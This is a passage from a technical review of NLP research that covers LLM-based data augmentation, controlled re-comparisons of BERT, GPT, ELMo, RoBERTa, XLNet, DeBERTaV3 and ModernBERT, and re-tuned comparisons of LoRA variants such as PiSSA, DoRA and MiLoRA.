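GPT-3.5 helped when it wrote new examples, but not when it paraphrased old ones. With 10 original examples and three samples in the prompt, its new examples raised BERT's score on SST-2 from 62.4 to 87.7, compared with 82.3 for the same number of additional real reviews. Scores also rose by 24.0 points on TREC and 8.7 on SNIPS, but fell by 4.9 on each irony task. Piedboeuf and Langlais found that GPT-3.5 had difficulty with irony and the language of tweets.

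The published size of this benefit still depends on the baseline. In *ZeroShotDataAug*, Ubani, Polat and Nielsen (2023) used ChatGPT to write examples from short task descriptions. They copied their plain BERT scores from Kumar and colleagues, but trained their own models for 12 epochs instead of eight and at a slightly higher learning rate. Their results beat the copied baseline by 25.2 points on SST-2, 11.8 on SNIPS and 26.7 on TREC. Compared with Piedboeuf and Langlais's baseline, the same results are 17.5 points higher on SST-2 and 8.5 higher on TREC, but 0.4 lower on SNIPS.

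ChatGPT's training data might have included the test texts, which would make its examples unusually useful. To check, Ubani and colleagues compared the generated texts with the test sets. On SST-2, no generated review shared more than 43% of its main words with a test review. This makes direct copying unlikely, though ChatGPT could still have learned from the test texts in less obvious ways.

In *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024) searched for good settings and then fine-tuned 267,300 classifiers. In most cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between augmenting the data with paraphrases from GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 and using an older method that inserts words with BERT. The advantage of paraphrasing was largest when there were only 5 to 20 original examples per label.

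### Later results on augmentation

Researchers have continued to report gains from the older methods. *Diversity-oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports average gains for BERT of 6.7% from EDA and 6.3% from back-translation on 12 datasets. EDA raised accuracy on MNLI from 42.8% to 55.9%, but slightly lowered it on SUBJ, where plain BERT already scored 95.8%. Either a poorly trained baseline or a real benefit on difficult tasks could produce this pattern. Training BERT with exact copies of the original examples in place of the augmented ones would help to distinguish these explanations.

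Inoshita (2026), *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, came close to running such a control. One of the 11 methods it compared, EmbSMOTE, adds no new text. It picks a point between the embeddings of similar training sentences with the same label, then adds another copy of the nearest real sentence to the training set. With 5,000 examples of 13 emotions, this raised DistilBERT's Macro-F1 from 46.0 to 59.7. Six methods that used large language models reached 52.1 to 56.0.

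Inoshita concludes that added examples should preserve the structure of each label's texts, and that variety matters less. But every model trained for three epochs, so the models with added examples got about 940 updates and the baseline got about 470. Training the baseline for six epochs would show how much of the 13.7-point gain came from the extra updates. In a separate test with 1,000 examples, one of the language-model methods scored 20.0 and EmbSMOTE scored 18.4, but the difference was smaller than the standard deviation across runs.

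Altered texts may be more useful for continued pretraining, an extra round of pretraining on texts from the task before fine-tuning. Shi and Lipani (2023) used back-translated sentences this way in *Rethink the Effectiveness of Text Data Augmentation*. They tested RoBERTa-large on seven tasks with three fine-tuning methods and 16 examples per label. They fine-tuned every model for up to 1,000 updates and ran a small learning-rate search, so a very short run is unlikely to have weakened the baseline.

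Continued pretraining with back-translated sentences improved the result in 18 of 21 cases and raised the average score from 74.9 to 77.0. Adding the same sentences to the labelled training data helped in only 11 of 21 cases and raised the average to about 75.5. However, Shi and Lipani used only five seeds. They also did not pretrain a control on the original sentences alone, so the gain may come from the extra pretraining and not from the back-translated text.

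*Optimizing Small Transformer-Based Language Models for Multi-Label Sentiment Analysis in Short Texts* (2025) reports that pretraining on a dataset extended with generated examples was less effective than fine-tuning on it directly. The generated examples improved every model in the study except RoBERTa-large, whose scores fell at every level of augmentation.

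## How much of BERT's lead, and of its successors' leads, came from better training?

Most of BERT's published lead over ELMo came from a newer type of network, more text and fine-tuning of the whole model, not from BERT's new pretraining task. More than half of its smaller lead over OpenAI's GPT remained when researchers trained both models under the same conditions. Comparisons among later models have also given mixed results.

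The techniques in the previous section started from the same pretrained BERT, so a fair comparison only needed better fine-tuning. Pretrained models can also differ in size, architecture, pretraining task, pretraining text and length of pretraining. Researchers can't find out what BERT would have learned from ten times as much text by searching its fine-tuning settings, so they have to pretrain the models again and keep as much as possible the same. They can match the text, the number of updates or the computing power, but rarely all three, because some models need more computing power per update.

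### BERT, GPT and ELMo under the same conditions

GPT learns to predict each word from the words before it. ELMo combines one model that reads from left to right with another that reads from right to left. BERT predicts hidden words, about 15% of the text, from the words on both sides of them. In the original papers, BERT scored 8.8 points higher than ELMo on GLUE and 4.7 higher than GPT, but it had also learned from more text than either. ELMo was at a further disadvantage because it used an older recurrent network instead of a transformer, and because its users left its weights fixed and passed its word vectors to a separate classifier.

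Nityasya, Wibowo and colleagues (2023), in *On “Scientific Debt” in NLP*, pretrained all three again on BERT's 3.3 billion words. They used the same 110-million-parameter transformer, batch size and number of updates, so that only the pretraining task and the direction of reading differed. They chose the pretraining learning rate separately for each model. For fine-tuning, they tried seven learning rates from 5e-6 to 2e-4 and two batch sizes, with three seeds each, for a total of 42 runs per model and task. They submitted the run with the best validation score to the GLUE website. The table gives average test scores.

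| Model | Original paper | Rerun, 1 million updates | Rerun, 200,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 78.0 | 74.8 |
| ELMo | 70.3 | 76.8 | – |
| GPT (left to right) | 74.4 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| GPT reversed (right to left) | – | 74.6 | 72.6 |
| GPT and reversed GPT combined | – | 76.3 | 75.9 |
| Two GPTs combined | – | 75.6 | – |

ELMo's deficit fell from 8.8 points to 1.2. The original gap splits into

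8.8 = 1.2 + 6.5 + 1.1,

where 6.5 is ELMo's gain under the new conditions and 1.1 is the drop in BERT's own score. More than half of BERT's drop comes from the small RTE task, where its score fell from 66.4 to 61.0.

Nityasya and colleagues attribute ELMo's gain to the transformer, the larger text collection and whole-model fine-tuning. They changed all of these at once, along with the tuning, so their experiment can't separate the effects. But GPT, which already had a transformer and whole-model fine-tuning, gained only 1.0 point from the rerun. Those two changes therefore probably explain most of ELMo's 6.5-point gain, and more text and better tuning explain a small part.

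The new ELMo also had an advantage over BERT, because it consisted of two transformers and so had twice as many parameters. Its score for each label was the average of the two models' probabilities:

p(label) = ½ p(label, left to right) + ½ p(label, right to left).

In preliminary tests, this scored about 0.5 points higher than ELMo's original way of combining them. Doubling the parameters seems to matter less than reading in both directions. Two left-to-right models together scored only 0.2 points more than one, while a left-to-right and a right-to-left model together scored 0.9 more.

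A larger gap remained for models that read in only one direction. GPT trailed BERT by 2.6 points, and a reversed version of GPT trailed BERT by 3.4. GPT's deficit may be larger, because its printed MNLI score of 87.4 looks like a misprint. That score is higher than the 86.7 of the much bigger BERT-large, and two such GPTs combined scored 83.5. If the correct figure were 82.4, GPT's average would be 74.8 and its deficit 3.3 points. Devlin and colleagues had attributed most of BERT's gain over GPT to BERT's design, and these results are consistent with that.

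The advantage of BERT's pretraining task depends on how long the models are pretrained. After 200,000 updates, GPT was only 0.5 points behind BERT, and the combined left-to-right and right-to-left models were 1.1 points ahead of it, although they needed twice as much pretraining. Nityasya and colleagues explain that BERT learns only from the hidden 15% of words in each batch, while GPT learns from every word.

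Their experiments took about 9,800 hours of computing on graphics processors, roughly enough to train BERT ten times from scratch.

### RoBERTa and the undertrained BERT

Several models soon overtook BERT, including XLNet, which learns to predict words in shuffled orders. Its developers trained it on nearly ten times as much text as BERT and four times as many sequences (stretches of text). In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) tested how well BERT's design could do with better pretraining. They kept the architecture and the task of predicting hidden words, but dropped a second task, in which BERT judges whether two passages belong together. They also used longer sequences and larger batches, hid different words on each pass, and tuned the peak learning rate and warm-up for each setup.

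The RoBERTa paper concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained". On the GLUE test set, RoBERTa averaged 88.5 and XLNet 88.4. Both scores come from combinations of several fine-tuned models, and this version of RoBERTa was trained on 160 GB of text, compared with BERT's 16 GB. We therefore can't use these scores to separate the effect of the training recipe from that of the extra text.

Liu and colleagues separated these effects by adding the text and the longer training in stages. The table gives validation scores for single large models, including scores on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset. The number of sequences is the batch size times the number of updates.

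| Model | Text | Sequences | MNLI | SST-2 | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 13 GB | 0.26 billion | 86.6 | 93.7 | 81.8 |
| XLNet | 13 GB | 0.26 billion | 88.4 | 94.4 | 87.8 |
| RoBERTa | 16 GB | 0.8 billion | 89.0 | 95.3 | 87.3 |
| XLNet, more text | 126 GB | 1 billion | 89.8 | 95.6 | 88.8 |
| RoBERTa, more text | 160 GB | 0.8 billion | 89.3 | 95.6 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa, more text, longest training | 160 GB | 4 billion | 90.2 | 96.4 | 89.4 |

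(The 13 GB and 16 GB collections contain the same books and Wikipedia articles, and the difference is probably due to cleaning.)

When both models were trained on matched text, RoBERTa beat BERT by 2.4 points on MNLI. Using ten times as much text added 0.3 points, and training five times as long added another 0.9. Two-thirds of the 3.6-point gain therefore came without new text. But RoBERTa processed about three times as many sequences as BERT in the matched-text comparison, so the 2.4 points reflect both better settings and longer training.

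The smaller models offer a cleaner comparison, because all of them were trained on the same text for one million updates, with a batch size of about 256. XLNet's lead over the published BERT-base was 5.0 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 1.5 on MNLI. Its lead over the best BERT-base that Liu and colleagues trained was 1.6 and 1.1 points. Better training of the baseline therefore removed most of the lead on SQuAD 2.0 and about a quarter of it on MNLI.

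The large models fit this pattern. After training on 0.8 billion sequences from a larger text collection, RoBERTa still trailed XLNet on MNLI and SQuAD 2.0. It led on all three tasks compared only after 4 billion sequences. So BERT's pretraining task can match XLNet's with more training, but these results don't show that it is as good with equal training. The comparison also used XLNet's published scores, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the rival models too.

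RoBERTa's batch-size experiments show how the learning rate can distort a comparison of training settings. The best rate was 1e-4 for batches of 256 sequences, 7e-4 for 2,000 and 1e-3 for 8,000. With these rates and the same number of passes through the text, MNLI accuracy stayed between 84.6% and 85.2%. A researcher who kept BERT's rate of 1e-4 for every batch size would have tested batches of 2,000 at a seventh of their best rate and batches of 8,000 at a tenth.

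### Encoders and decoders with the same recipe

BERT is an encoder, which reads a whole text at once, while GPT is a decoder, which reads only the words before the one it is predicting. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) repeated this comparison with modern methods and far more text. They trained pairs of models at six sizes, on up to 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The models in each pair differed only in their pretraining task and direction of reading.

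They published the full fine-tuning search for GLUE, which covers five learning rates, four weight-decay values, two batch sizes and four training lengths, or 160 combinations per model. The table compares the pairs on MNLI and on a set of generative tasks, such as completing a passage or answering questions without fine-tuning.

| Parameters | Encoder, MNLI | Decoder, MNLI | Encoder, generative | Decoder, generative |
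|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
| 32 million | 83.4 | 80.4 | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 39.1 | 41.8 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 |

At every size, the encoder scored 1.9 to 3.6 points higher than the decoder on MNLI. The 150-million-parameter encoder beat the 400-million-parameter decoder by 1.0 point. The 400-million-parameter encoder also beat the largest decoder, but the two largest models were trained on a third as much text as the others. On generative tasks, the decoders led at every size, and by 8.3 points at the largest.

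The encoder and decoder in each pair shared a pretraining learning rate, which could have favoured one of them, as in the earlier example of two methods with different best rates. The training recipe was also based on that of an encoder, ModernBERT. Weller and colleagues address this concern by comparing their models with the best open models of similar size. For example, their largest decoder averaged 59.0 on the generative tasks, compared with 56.6 for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The shared settings therefore can't have been very bad for decoders, though separate tuning might still change the size of the gaps.

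They also trained finished decoders further as encoders, on 50 billion tokens. At 400 million parameters, such a model reached 87.6 on MNLI, 3.7 points below the one trained as an encoder from the start. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, however, had found in 2025 that starting with next-word prediction and then switching to encoder training was better in nearly all cases. But they pretrained on only 100 billion tokens, and Weller and colleagues suspect that next-word prediction has an advantage in short training because the model learns from every token. GPT's small deficit after 200,000 updates supports this explanation.

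The comparison with the original BERT is less controlled. The 150-million-parameter encoder averaged 88.9 on GLUE, against 84.7 for BERT-base, but it had a newer architecture and was trained on much more text. The BERT scores also probably don't come from the 160-combination search. All eight of BERT-large's scores match those in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), which introduced ModernBERT and took its scores for earlier models from the literature.

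### ModernBERT and DeBERTaV3 on the same text

ModernBERT's developers tuned their own model on each GLUE task and compared the results with published scores for DeBERTaV3. The base-sized ModernBERT scored 88.4 to DeBERTaV3's 88.1, but the large DeBERTaV3 was ahead on seven of eight tasks. Because they did not release ModernBERT's training data, other researchers could not tell whether its gains came from its design or its data.

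In *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) compared the two designs on French. They pretrained a ModernBERT on the same 275 billion tokens used for two existing French models, one built like DeBERTaV3 and the other like RoBERTa. They then searched for the best fine-tuning hyperparameters for each model on each task and averaged the results of those settings over five seeds.

| Design | Finding names (F1) | Answering questions (F1) | Product reviews | Paraphrases | XNLI |
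|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 91.99 | 80.39 | 95.07 | 92.00 | 81.75 |
| ModernBERT | 92.03 | 81.34 | 95.18 | 92.79 | 83.28 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 93.40 | 83.04 | 95.63 | 93.06 | 84.82 |

XNLI is a multilingual version of MNLI. DeBERTaV3 beat ModernBERT on all five tasks, by 0.3 to 1.7 points, although it was trained on the text only once and ModernBERT more than three times. ModernBERT beat the RoBERTa design on every task, but its lead at finding names was only 0.04 points.

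Although both models were trained on the same text, DeBERTaV3 needed about 2,700 GPU-hours and ModernBERT only 1,300, partly because ModernBERT used faster software that was not available for DeBERTaV3 at the time. ModernBERT would therefore look better in a comparison that gave each model the same number of hours. Better data did not seem to help it much, since a second ModernBERT, trained on a filtered collection with three times as many distinct tokens, scored within 0.6 points of the first on every task.

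Tuning mattered more for ModernBERT than for the older designs. Antoun and colleagues found it particularly sensitive to the learning rate, and some of its question-answering runs failed to converge. A short search of ModernBERT's hyperparameters could easily have exaggerated DeBERTaV3's lead. The researchers also kept most of ModernBERT's original pretraining settings, so tuning those might improve it further.

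DeBERTaV3 and ModernBERT differ in both architecture and pretraining task. DeBERTaV3 uses replaced-token detection, introduced with ELECTRA, in which a small helper model swaps some words for plausible alternatives and the main model learns to mark which words are new. The French comparison can't separate the effect of this task from that of DeBERTaV3's attention mechanism.

### Settings scaled to computing power

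Dervishi, Videau and LeCun (2026), in *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders*, compared pretraining tasks by training a modern BERT and an ELECTRA with the same encoder on the same 50 billion tokens. They also trained their own model, CrossBERT, which adds a small second network to predict the hidden words so that the encoder doesn't have to.

The table shows GLUE scores after normal fine-tuning and with a frozen encoder, where only a linear classifier is trained on the encoder's averaged output. The last column shows scores on MTEB, a benchmark for embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts in tasks such as search.

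| Model | GLUE, fine-tuned | GLUE, frozen | MTEB, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.4 | 67.4 | 53.9 |
| CrossBERT | 86.6 | 73.8 | 54.1 |
| ELECTRA | 87.8 | 76.9 | 49.0 |

Replaced-token detection, the pretraining task used in ELECTRA, raised BERT's fine-tuned GLUE score by 1.4 points but lowered its MTEB score by 4.9. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the French DeBERTaV3 also does badly on embeddings, scoring 31.2 against 51.7 for the RoBERTa design. Antoun and colleagues blamed the architecture, while Shtopko and colleagues blame the pretraining task. ELECTRA's low MTEB score supports the second explanation, because ELECTRA had the same encoder as BERT.

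All three models used a pretraining learning rate of 6e-4, so this comparison has the shared-rate problem too. For a second set of experiments, Dervishi and colleagues scaled the rate to the computing budget. They searched learning rates and batch sizes on smaller CrossBERT models, fitted a formula to the best results, and used a similar formula from earlier work for BERT. With C as the total number of arithmetic operations, the learning rates are

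BERT: η = 69.18 × C^(−0.24)

CrossBERT: η = 564.6 × C^(−0.279).

The formulas give learning rates of about 0.0028 for BERT and 0.0045 for CrossBERT at 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, and about 0.0008 and 0.0010 at 4 × 10²⁰. For the budgets in the table above, they give 0.0012 and 0.0019, two to three times the shared rate. That doesn't prove the shared rate was too low, because the batches were also smaller than the formulas recommend, and smaller batches usually need lower rates.

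Even fitted formulas did not remove the need for tuning. With about a billion parameters and 10²¹ operations, CrossBERT scored 81.0 on frozen GLUE, BERT 63.0 and ELECTRA 66.5. Dervishi and colleagues then tried other settings for the two baselines. ELECTRA rose to 80.4, so CrossBERT's lead over it splits into

14.5 = 0.6 + 13.9.

ELECTRA's poor settings accounted for 13.9 points of CrossBERT's lead. The remaining 0.6 points are weak evidence that CrossBERT is better, because each model was ahead on four of the eight tasks. Dervishi and colleagues count ELECTRA's sensitivity to its settings against it, since CrossBERT did well without such a search, but ease of tuning is separate from the best score a model can reach.

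BERT improved only to 64.6 after changes to its seeds, learning rate and batch size, so CrossBERT kept a lead of 16.4 points. Some of that lead may come from BERT's settings, since a BERT with 2 billion parameters and different settings reached 72.2, which is hard to reconcile with a steady decline as the model grows. The lead also applies only to frozen encoders at this size. In the smaller experiment, with normal fine-tuning, BERT was 0.2 points behind.

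## Do improved versions of LoRA beat plain LoRA once each has its own learning rate?

Most improved versions of LoRA do not clearly beat plain LoRA once each method has its own learning rate. The remaining leads are mostly below two points and vary with the model and the task. LoRA is a way to fine-tune large language models with modest computing resources, and researchers have published dozens of variants. In 2026, three teams compared plain LoRA with some of these variants again, searching for good settings for each method. All the methods start from the same pretrained model, so the teams only had to repeat the fine-tuning.

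### How LoRA works

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in a model, which takes a great deal of memory when there are billions of them. In 2021, Hu, Shen and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs less memory because it freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them.

A layer of the model multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, with p rows and q columns. LoRA adds a second term to the output h:

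h = Wx + (α/r) BAx.

Only A and B change during training. A has r rows and q columns, and B has p rows and r columns, where r is called the rank. The researcher chooses the scaling factor α in advance. The layer has r(p + q) trainable weights instead of pq. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table and a rank of 8, that means 65,536 trainable weights instead of 16.8 million.

A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the correction is zero at first and training begins from the unchanged model. After training, the user can add the correction to W, so the finished model runs as fast as the original.

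### What the variants change

Several variants change only the starting values of A and B. PiSSA uses singular value decomposition, which writes W as a sum of simple parts ordered from largest to smallest:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Singular value decomposition splits the weight matrix W into a sum of parts, each a column u times a row vᵀ, scaled by its size σ. PiSSA puts the r largest parts into A and B and freezes the rest. MiLoRA trains the r smallest parts instead. LoRA-GA decomposes the gradient of the full weights rather than the weights, so that the first update resembles a step of full fine-tuning. In all three methods, BA starts at a nonzero value B₀A₀, so the frozen weights become W − B₀A₀ to keep the starting model unchanged.

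DoRA changes the form of the correction. It treats each column of the weights as a length and a direction, and trains the two separately:

W′ = s × (W + BA) / ‖W + BA‖.

Here ‖W + BA‖ is the length of each column, and s holds the new lengths, which training adjusts along with A and B.

### The gains their papers reported

LoRA starts slowly because B is zero, which makes the first gradients small. In *PiSSA*, Meng, Wang and Zhang (2024) argued that their starting values avoid this. They fine-tuned three models on 100,000 maths problems with worked answers and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. PiSSA raised the score from LoRA's 42.3 to 53.1 for Llama 2 7B, from 67.7 to 72.9 for Mistral 7B and from 74.9 to 77.9 for Gemma 7B.

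In the PiSSA paper, PiSSA also beat LoRA with larger models, more data, longer training and ranks from 1 to 128. But the paper describes only one learning rate, 2e-5, and one batch size, 128, for these experiments. PiSSA's lead could therefore still depend on the learning rate, even though it held across models and ranks.

*DoRA* (2024) reports that DoRA consistently outperforms LoRA on language and vision-language tasks. In results NVIDIA (2024) published with the code, Llama 3 8B averaged 80.8 on eight commonsense tasks with LoRA and 85.2 with DoRA. DoRA still reached 85.0 at half the rank.

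### How often researchers tuned plain LoRA

In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked how 64 papers on LoRA variants had tuned plain LoRA. Of these papers, 54 came from major conferences and journals and ten were preprints. Lee, Ko and colleagues counted the learning rate or batch size as tuned if a paper's researchers had tried at least three values for plain LoRA, and the rank as tuned if they had tried at least two.

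Only 18 papers met this standard for the learning rate. Lee and colleagues describe the other 46 as using a fixed rate, although a few, including the LoRA-GA paper, had tried two rates. Just one paper, on a method called FourierFT, searched the learning rate, batch size and rank together. Most papers compared different ranks, but only two searched the batch size.

A search on a single model and task was enough to meet the standard, but searches on BERT-style models didn't count. Plain LoRA could also have scored well at a fixed learning rate if that rate happened to suit it. To find out, Lee and colleagues re-tested nine variants. Eight of them, including PiSSA, DoRA and LoRA-GA, came from papers that had not met the standard for the learning rate.

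### Plain LoRA and its variants after tuning

The re-test used four models, from Qwen3-0.6B to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, on maths, commonsense questions, code and following instructions. Lee and colleagues tried four learning rates for every factor of ten, over ranges wide enough to include the rate at which each method performed best.

Running every method on every model was not feasible. Only the comparisons on Qwen3-0.6B (maths) and Gemma-3-1B (commonsense) include all ten methods, counting plain LoRA. Most other comparisons include LoRA, PiSSA, MiLoRA, DoRA and Init[AB], which gives both LoRA matrices, A and B, random starting values. The instruction-following comparisons include only LoRA and DoRA.

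The next table shows the average scores of LoRA and PiSSA on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of problems. Both methods fine-tune Llama 2 7B with a rank of 128 and a batch size of 128.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2e-5 | 22.69 | 29.84 | +7.15 |
| 6.3e-5 | 27.79 | 33.44 | +5.65 |
| 2e-4 | 32.62 | 35.31 | +2.69 |
| 3.6e-4 | 34.85 | 34.99 | +0.14 |
| 6.3e-4 | 35.66 | 31.59 | −4.07 |
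| 1.1e-3 | 0.00 | 27.83 | +27.83 |
| Best rate for each | 35.66 | 35.31 | −0.35 |

The first row uses the learning rate from the PiSSA paper, where PiSSA led by 6.4 points on the same average, so Lee and colleagues reproduced the original lead quite closely. The lead disappeared when each method had its own learning rate. Switching from 2e-5 to each method's best rate raised LoRA's score by 13.0 points and PiSSA's by 5.5.

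On Qwen3-0.6B, the best maths scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other. GraLoRA, which gives each block of the weight table its own small correction, came first, 0.02 points ahead of LoRA-GA. PiSSA did best at a learning rate of 2e-5, and LoRA at a rate ten times higher, 2e-4. PiSSA led LoRA by 1.1 points when both used PiSSA's best rate, but trailed by 5.8 points when both used LoRA's.

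The five methods' best scores were also close on the larger models. The highest and lowest differed by 0.5 points for Gemma-3-1B on maths, by 0.4 on maths and 1.8 on code for Llama 2 7B, and by 1.8 for Llama 2 13B on maths. The methods stayed close when Lee and colleagues varied the size of the training set from 5,000 to 395,000 examples, or trained for up to three epochs.

These peaks are the highest test scores in each search, so the winner's curse probably raises all of them slightly.

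### A comparison of 20 variants

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared plain LoRA with 20 variants in more than 3,000 experiments on text generation, language understanding and image classification. The study found that LoRA and its variants were much more sensitive to the learning rate than to other settings. With suitable settings, plain LoRA matched or beat most of the variants.

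A shared learning rate could make a comparison of LoRA-GA with plain LoRA misleading. In the re-test by Lee and colleagues, LoRA-GA's best rate on Qwen3-0.6B was about 18 times lower than LoRA's. Plain LoRA also starts slowly. The gradient for its matrix A is proportional to its matrix B, which starts at zero, so A does not change in the first update and changes slowly while B is small. A researcher who tested both methods only at very low rates would mainly be comparing how quickly each one starts to learn.

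He and colleagues also describe variants that raise the rank of the correction without adding trainable weights. One of them, RaSA, shares part of the correction between layers. If a model has L layers and shares k of the r ranks, each layer's correction has an effective rank of

(r − k) + Lk.

With 32 layers, a rank of 8 and one shared rank, that gives a rank of 39 for about the same number of trainable weights as plain LoRA. RaSA can therefore represent corrections that plain LoRA of the same size cannot, and a better learning rate would not change that. But a higher rank doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

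### Batch size and the contradiction between PiSSA and MiLoRA

PiSSA trains the largest parts of the weights and MiLoRA the smallest, yet both papers reported gains over plain LoRA on the same benchmarks. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, traced this contradiction to the batch size. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 100,000 maths problems with nine batch sizes, searched the learning rate separately for each, and averaged the results over three seeds. PiSSA did better with large batches and MiLoRA with small ones. The MiLoRA paper had used smaller batches than the PiSSA paper, so each paper had tested its method at a batch size where it did relatively well. Plain LoRA beat both when each method used its best batch size.

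Lee and colleagues' results show the same reversal, but it is tiny. On Llama 2 7B at rank 128, MiLoRA's peak was 0.2 points above PiSSA's with a batch size of 16 and 0.1 points below it with a batch size of 128.

The two teams disagree about whether learning rate or batch size matters more. Lee and colleagues recommend searching the learning rate first. When they fixed PiSSA's learning rate at 2e-5 on Gemma-3-1B and varied only the batch size, its best score was 16.1. When they fixed the batch size at 16, 64 or 128 and varied the learning rate, its best score was about 20.6 each time. Lee and Lee object that these experiments cover too few batch sizes. In their own experiments, batch size changed accuracy by more than 10 points, even when they searched the learning rate separately for each size.

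Both results can be right, because they cover different ranges of batch size. Lee and colleagues also found that the peak performance of LoRA and PiSSA began to fall at a batch size of 256. With 100,000 examples and one epoch, a batch size of 16 gives 6,250 updates, but a batch size of 512 gives only about 195. To test whether the number of updates mattered, Lee and Lee gave every batch size 200 updates. Larger batches then did better up to a point, so part of their disadvantage had come from too few updates. Tuning the learning rate seems to be enough for moderate batch sizes, but it can't fully make up for a very large batch.

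Few papers search over both settings, partly because doing so takes so much computing. Lee and Lee needed about 1,058 GPU-hours to test one method across all nine batch sizes.

### Why the best learning rates differ

Lee and colleagues propose that the best learning rate depends on how sharply the loss curves at the start of training. Consider a model with one weight w and a loss of ½λw², where λ measures the curvature. The gradient is λw, so one update gives

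w ← w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w.

If the learning rate η is 1/λ, where λ is the curvature, the weight reaches the minimum at zero in one step. If η is greater than 2/λ, each step takes it farther away. Doubling the curvature therefore halves both the best rate and the highest rate that still works.

A real model has many weights, and the curvature of its loss differs by direction. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives of the loss, and its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. That direction limits the learning rate, so in theory the best rate is roughly proportional to 1/λ_max.

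PiSSA's higher curvature probably comes from its larger starting matrices. A small change in A alters the layer's weights by B times that change. Plain LoRA starts with B at zero, so the change has no effect at first, whereas PiSSA starts with large values in B, so the same change affects the model much more.

To test the explanation, Lee and colleagues estimated λ_max for A and B in each layer before training, using 500 maths examples. They used the Lanczos algorithm, which finds the largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Hessian, so they didn't need the whole table. One layer took about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

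The table shows their values for one part of layer 20 of Qwen3-0.6B, next to the best learning rates for the whole model. OLoRA is another variant that takes its starting values from the pretrained weights.

| Method | λ_max in layer 20 | Curvature relative to LoRA | Best rate compared with LoRA's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 4.7 | 1 | same |
| Init[AB] | 8.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 times lower |
| MiLoRA | 8.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 times lower |
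| PiSSA | 53.8 | 11 | 10 times lower |
| LoRA-GA | 264.7 | 56 | 18 times lower |
| OLoRA | 297.3 | 63 | 18 times lower |

Methods with higher curvature generally needed lower learning rates, but not in proportion. LoRA-GA had 56 times LoRA's curvature in this layer but needed a rate only 18 times lower. The relation also roughly held on Gemma-3-1B and Llama 2 7B, where PiSSA again had much higher curvature than LoRA and its best rate was about two to three times lower.

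Lee and Lee criticize this method because it measures curvature only at the starting point, though curvature changes during training. They add that rules derived for simple gradient descent don't transfer reliably to optimizers like Adam. The explanation also can't account for DoRA, which has the same initial curvature as plain LoRA according to Lee and colleagues, who left such methods for later work. An estimate of λ_max may still help a researcher choose where to start a search, but it can't replace the search.

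### What remains for the variants

Some variants still beat plain LoRA after tuning, but none does so in every case. The next table shows each variant's lead over LoRA on Llama 2 7B, calculated from Lee and colleagues' published scores. Each score is the method's best across all learning rates and two batch sizes, 16 and 128.

| Task and rank | DoRA | Init[AB] | MiLoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
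| Maths, rank 8 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| Maths, rank 32 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Maths, rank 128 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Code, rank 8 | −2.3 | −0.5 | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| Code, rank 32 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −1.6 | −2.7 |
| Code, rank 128 | +0.8 | +0.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

DoRA and Init[AB] lead slightly on maths at every rank, but plain LoRA beats all four variants on code at ranks 8 and 32. Lee and colleagues ran each setting only once on Llama 2, so differences below a point could easily be due to chance.

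With three runs per setting on Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA trailed LoRA on maths by up to 1.7 points at ranks up to 32 and led by 0.2 to 0.3 points at ranks 128 and 256. PiSSA also did relatively better on maths at higher ranks on Llama 2 7B, so this pattern may be real. DoRA's results are less consistent. At rank 8, it led LoRA on code by about 1 point with Gemma-3-1B but trailed by 2.3 points with Llama 2 7B.

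A variant can also be useful if it works well at an untuned learning rate. PiSSA learns faster than LoRA at low rates, and on Llama 2 7B with a batch size of 128 it still scored 27.8 at a rate where LoRA scored zero. But with a batch size of 16 and a rate of 6.3e-4, PiSSA scored 16.8 and LoRA scored 27.4. Someone who can do only one run might choose PiSSA at a low rate, but plain LoRA at a higher rate would usually do about as well.

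The re-tests don't rule out larger gains in other settings. Lee and colleagues tested only decoder models with at most 13 billion parameters, and did not test the vision-language models in the DoRA paper. They also took most of their fixed settings from the PiSSA paper. The DoRA and MiLoRA papers used a different learning-rate schedule, some dropout and a different warm-up, so those methods might do better with their original settings. Lee and colleagues name LoRA-One, a method related to LoRA-GA that they did not test, as a possible exception. The LoRA-One paper reported a lead of about 2% over LoRA on Llama after a thorough search of learning rates.

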